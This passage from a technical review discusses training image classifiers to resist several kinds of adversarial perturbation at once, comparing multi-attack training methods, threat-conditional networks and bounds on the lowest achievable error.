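Training on l1 noise (+0.579) and on Gabor patterns (+0.711) also raised the total. Training on any of the other seven attacks lowered it, most of all JPEG compression (−0.991) and wood-like patterns (−1.189). The entries in the smaller matrix add up to −0.355 and those in the larger one to −1.578, so the network lost more accuracy than it gained.

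This net loss is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks. Each round started from the network the previous round had produced, so the changes for any one attack add up to its final accuracy minus its starting accuracy. The matrix therefore covers only one sequence of rounds, and a different order could have given a different total. If the rounds followed the order the attacks are listed in, Gabor training came just after four rounds that had together lowered the total by 2.107, so some of its gain may have been recovery of accuracy lost in those rounds.

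The asymmetry between l-infinity and l2 noise is also evidence against a strict conflict, because l-infinity training improved robustness to both. No training could do that if robustness to one ruled out robustness to the other at these strengths. A milder trade-off is still possible, because a network that is not yet as robust as it can be may improve against both attacks before gains against one reduce its robustness to the other.

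Training on an attack called Pixel lowered accuracy under Pixel itself, which conflict between attacks does not explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss surface is still rough early in fine-tuning and that three passes may have been too few.

### How far the weights can safely move

Wang and colleagues explain the losses by parameter drift, meaning that training on a new attack moves the weights too far from values that worked for the old ones. Suppose a network has trained on one attack and then trains on a second, which moves its weights by $\Delta\theta$. Let $R_{\text{avg}}$ be the average of its worst-case losses under the two attacks. They show that this average should not rise if

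$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}},\qquad \psi<90^\circ .$$

Here $\psi$ is the angle between the gradient of the average loss and the gradient of the second attack's loss, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the average loss at the starting weights. The bound comes from approximating the loss by a slope plus a curve:

$$\Delta R_{\text{avg}}\lesssim-\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2 .$$

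If the gradient has size 0.5, $\cos\psi$ is 0.6 and the curvature is 3, the limit on the size of a move is 0.2. A move of 0.1 lowers the average loss by at least 0.015, while a move of 0.3 could raise it by up to 0.045. The approximation holds only for small moves. Estimates of the gradient, angle and curvature from small batches of images are also noisy, so Wang and colleagues treat them only as guidance.

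The formula shows that the average loss can rise even when the gradients do not conflict. If both point in exactly the same direction, so that $\cos\psi$ is 1, a large enough step still overshoots.

Wang and colleagues go further and attribute the drift to conflicting gradients, which they say stem from the attacks' different constraints. But gradients only describe how each loss slopes at the current weights, so they can conflict even when other weights would give low losses on both attacks. The task itself contains a conflict only if no such weights exist. In the invented example, noise and rotation pull in opposite directions at setting 2 in both cases, although in one case setting 5 suits both attacks.

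### Choosing the attack as a bandit problem

The remedy in the same study is to switch attacks often and favour those that improve robustness overall. Choosing the next attack is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance playing the one that has paid best so far against trying the others. Here each attack type is a machine, and the payout is the improvement in robustness.

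An attack's reward $R_v$ has two parts. One is how fast the network's loss under that attack has been falling. The other is its effect on the remaining attacks. If the loss under JPEG attacks rises between two JPEG steps, every attack used in between takes a share of the blame in proportion to how often training used it. The score and the probability of choosing attack $v$ are then

$$\tilde R_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}},\qquad \pi_v=\frac{w_v\tilde R_v}{\sum_j w_j\tilde R_j},$$

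where $N_v$ is how often training has used the attack, $w_v$ is its importance, and $\alpha$ is 10 in the main experiments. The square root gives rarely used attacks a bonus. Suppose there are two equally important attacks, each used 50 times, with rewards of 0.05 and −0.02. Their scores are about 2.08 and 1.25, so the next step uses the first attack with a probability of about 62%.

The table compares this rule with other ways of fine-tuning the same starting networks for ten passes. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. Accuracies are weighted averages over the 21 attacks, in per cent:

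| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in a fixed order | 51.23 | 27.12 | 53.03 | 40 minutes |
| Random attack at each step | 51.41 | 27.53 | 55.91 | 40 minutes |
| E-AT | 51.50 | 27.62 | 56.32 | 40 minutes |
| All attacks, gradients averaged | 51.46 | 27.43 | 56.33 | 13.1 hours |
| All attacks, conflicting gradients adjusted | 52.07 | 28.14 | 57.58 | 13.3 hours |
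| Bandit rule | 51.79 | 27.99 | 57.76 | 40 minutes |

The bandit rule's main advantage is speed. It came close to the best method in about a twentieth of the time, and it had the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets.

The fifth row, PCGrad, is better evidence on whether the attacks conflict. PCGrad computes a gradient for each attack and removes the parts that work against one another. It beat plain averaging by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on SVHN. If conflicting gradients were the main obstacle, removing the conflict should have helped more. However, all the methods started from the same networks and trained only briefly, which may have limited them equally.

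The study also proves that randomised training of this kind converges, but the proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which rules out poor local optima. The results don't include specialist networks for each attack, so they don't show how much accuracy a single network loses.

### A network that receives the attack strength

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, compared one network with specialists, but only for different strengths of a single attack type. They trained a separate network for each of five l-infinity limits, from 0 (no attack) to 8/255. Each specialist was almost always the best at its own strength and did worse at others. For example, the one trained at 1/255 scored 86.80% at that strength and 20.50% at 8/255.

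Their alternative, the Threat Conditional Network, receives the attack strength $\varepsilon$ as an extra input. A small added network converts $\varepsilon$ into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal features $F(x)$:

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\varepsilon).$$

The added parts increase the number of parameters by 4.6%. During training, each attack strength is drawn at random and the network receives the correct value. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, in per cent. The uninformed network also trained on random strengths but never received them as an input:

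| Attack strength | Specialist for that strength | Conditional, correct strength | Conditional, always given 8/255 | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 93.85 | 87.44 | 87.59 |
| 1/255 | 86.80 | 87.46 | 83.73 | 83.78 |
| 2/255 | 79.28 | 80.49 | 79.58 | 78.58 |
| 4/255 | 65.51 | 66.36 | 69.80 | 67.01 |
| 8/255 | 43.10 | 45.16 | 45.16 | 39.21 |

Given the correct attack strength, one network with 11.69 million parameters nearly matched or beat all five specialists, which have 55.87 million between them. This suggests that capacity isn't the limit. Most of what the specialists learn must be shared. The scaling factors reported for each layer changed by less than 4% between no attack and the strongest attack.

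The result is much weaker under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the conditional network's accuracy dropped to 25.28% and the specialist's to 31.29%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, the figures were 24.47% and 37.51%. These figures contradict Hou and Liu's claim that their network matches or surpasses the best specialist under every attack they tried. The conditional network's larger drop suggests that some of its apparent robustness came from masked gradients. The specialists weren't strong either. Croce and Hein's l-infinity specialist, also a ResNet-18, scored 48.1% at the same limit under a similar test. The argument about capacity is therefore fairly good for mild attacks but doubtful at 8/255.

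On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, the conditional network scored below the specialists even under PGD. With ResNet-18, it scored 54.99% on clean images and 34.01% at 8/255, against 60.40% and 36.76% for the specialists. With the WideResNet, it scored 21.82% at 8/255, against 39.61% for the specialist. The gap at 8/255 was much wider for the larger network, so a lack of parameters is unlikely to be the cause. On news articles, using a BERT text classifier, the conditional network scored 19.8% under the strongest word-substitution attack, against 23.3% for the specialist.

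### Why the extra input matters

A network that receives the attack strength can label the same image differently at different strengths. It is in effect a family of classifiers that share most of their weights, so it can succeed even where no single classifier could. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, no classifier that receives only the input does better than guessing on average across the two attacks. But a classifier that also received the attack type could use the strong feature under l-infinity noise and the weak ones under l1 noise. With the numbers used earlier, it would score 95% and almost 98%, respectively. The conditional network's success is therefore evidence about capacity, but little evidence about whether the attacks conflict.

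An attacker is also unlikely to reveal the strength of an attack. When Hou and Liu gave their network an input strength of 0 but attacked it at 8/255, its accuracy was 11.68%. Always setting the input to 8/255 was much safer, although a constant input gives the network no information about the attack. Accuracy then averaged 73.14% over the five strengths, compared with 71.23% for the uninformed network and 74.66% with the correct input. But clean accuracy was more than six points lower than with the correct input. Hou and Liu leave estimating an unknown strength to future work.

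At strength 4/255, the network did 3.4 points better when given the wrong strength (8/255) than when given the right one. It had evidently not learned the best behaviour for each strength, which is a shortfall in training.

The experiment is also limited as a test of conflict between attack types, because its five perturbation sets are nested and the one for 8/255 contains all the others. Union accuracy across the five is therefore the same as accuracy at 8/255, and the specialist for that strength is already trained for the union. The weaker attacks add the familiar trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. This limitation does not apply to L1 and l-infinity noise, because neither set contains the other.

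### One uninformed network against the specialists

A single network that receives only the image and matches every specialist would be more decisive evidence. It would show that any conflict is too small to matter for those attacks, at the accuracies specialists can reach. Failing to train such a network would prove less, because a better training method might still succeed.

*Generalist++* comes closest. It trains one copy of a network on l-infinity noise and another on l2 noise, while a third set of weights keeps a running average of the two. From pass 75 of 120, the method periodically copies the average back into both specialists so that they don't drift apart. The final network is the average, and it has the same size as an ordinary one. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack results were:

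| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity noise only | 84.32 | 44.37 | 56.99 |
| Both, losses averaged | 85.61 | 39.48 | 61.34 |
| Multi steepest descent | 82.91 | 46.08 | 58.97 |
| *Generalist++* | 86.94 | 46.24 | 65.09 |

The averaged network beat the l-infinity specialist under l-infinity noise without giving up clean accuracy or l2 robustness. It also beat joint training on the same two attacks by about seven and four points. Both methods used the same network and attack types, so much of the apparent conflict in the second row came from the training.

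This isn't yet a full pass. The comparison has no l2 specialist and leaves out l1 noise, which usually causes the most trouble for networks trained on l-infinity noise. The l-infinity specialist also scores below the 48.1% that Croce and Hein reached. Keeping a running average of the weights often helps by itself, so a fair comparison would average the specialists' weights too.

*Robust CurveMoE* also works without any information about the attack. Its router chooses an expert based on the image, which the attacker can alter to influence the choice. An l-infinity attacker could, for example, steer the input towards an expert that mainly resists l1 noise. The method therefore excludes any expert whose accuracy under the attack it handles worst is more than two percentage points below that of the best candidate. On CIFAR-100, it scored 19.71% under l-infinity noise alone, only about 1.5 points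 above its union accuracy, so the other attacks added few failures. The strongest baseline, an earlier method that picks a single network from a curve between two specialists, had a union accuracy of 15.86%. It remains unclear how a well-trained l-infinity specialist of the same size would do.

### The lowest achievable union error

The other way to settle the matter is to work out the lowest union error that any classifier could have on real images. For a single norm, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that no two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were closer than 0.212 in l-infinity distance. Attacks usually change each pixel value by at most 0.031, so an attacked training image is still at least 0.181 away from every training image in another class. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest training image would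 therefore label it correctly.

This works because the classifier has the original image to compare with. A new image may be far from every training image, so the result doesn't show that a network can learn to be robust on new images. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy in robust networks, and showed that dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrowed these gaps. They blame current training methods for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

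Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, give a method that works for any perturbation set. They draw a graph in which each point is a labelled image. A link joins images from different classes if an attacker could turn all of them into the same picture. No classifier can reliably label that picture, so its chances of being right on the linked images add up to at most 1. Writing $q_v$ for the chance of being right on image $v$ under attack and $p_v$ for the image's share of the data, the best achievable accuracy is

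$$\max_q\sum_v p_v q_v\quad\text{subject to } q_v\ge0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le1\ \text{ for every link } e.$$

Suppose there are three equally common images, each from a different class. If an attack can make any two of them identical but not all three, the best classifier is right half the time on each image. If an attack can make all three identical, the best classifier is right only a third of the time.

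Dai and colleagues computed the lowest achievable error only for l2 noise. When classifying planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network couldn't get its error much below 0.6 at a noise strength where the lowest achievable error was close to zero. Random guessing would give about 0.67. The network failed on its own training images, so overfitting can't explain the gap. They leave open whether the network's design or its optimisation caused it, although larger networks helped only slightly at low strengths and not at all at high ones.

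Their results also show that the usual l-infinity and l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255 and 0.5, do not conflict on the training images. With all ten classes, the lowest achievable error on those images was zero at an l2 limit of 2.0. Changing every number in an image by 8/255 gives an l2 size of about 1.74, so the l2 set of size 2.0 contains both of the usual attack sets. Some classifier therefore labels all the training images correctly under both attacks.

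The question remains open for l1 noise, because an l1 change of 12 can have an l2 size of about 3.5, which is outside that limit. A researcher could test it by building a graph that links two images whenever any attack on one could produce the same picture as any attack on the other, for example l1 noise on a cat and l-infinity noise on a dog. If the lowest achievable error for the union of attacks were higher than for each attack alone, the difference would measure the conflict in the task. Rotations could go into the same graph, but their links would be harder to find, and the method already takes a lot of computation at high attack strengths.

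A sample of images can understate the conflict, because adding images can create links but can't remove them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) instead considers the underlying distribution, and proves that robust classification has an irreducible error greater than the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could have on unaltered inputs. This may be consistent with the zero found on CIFAR-10, since a distribution can include ambiguous images that a particular collection doesn't. The bound covers one perturbation set at a time, so it doesn't address conflict between attack types.

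Even if the union error were zero, better optimisation might not be enough, because the network may also need more data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) describe a task in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data. They also found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10. A shortage of data is consistent with the results of Tramèr and Boneh's multi-attack networks, which fell short only on new images. Training a multi-attack network and its specialists on increasing amounts of data would show whether the gap between them closes.
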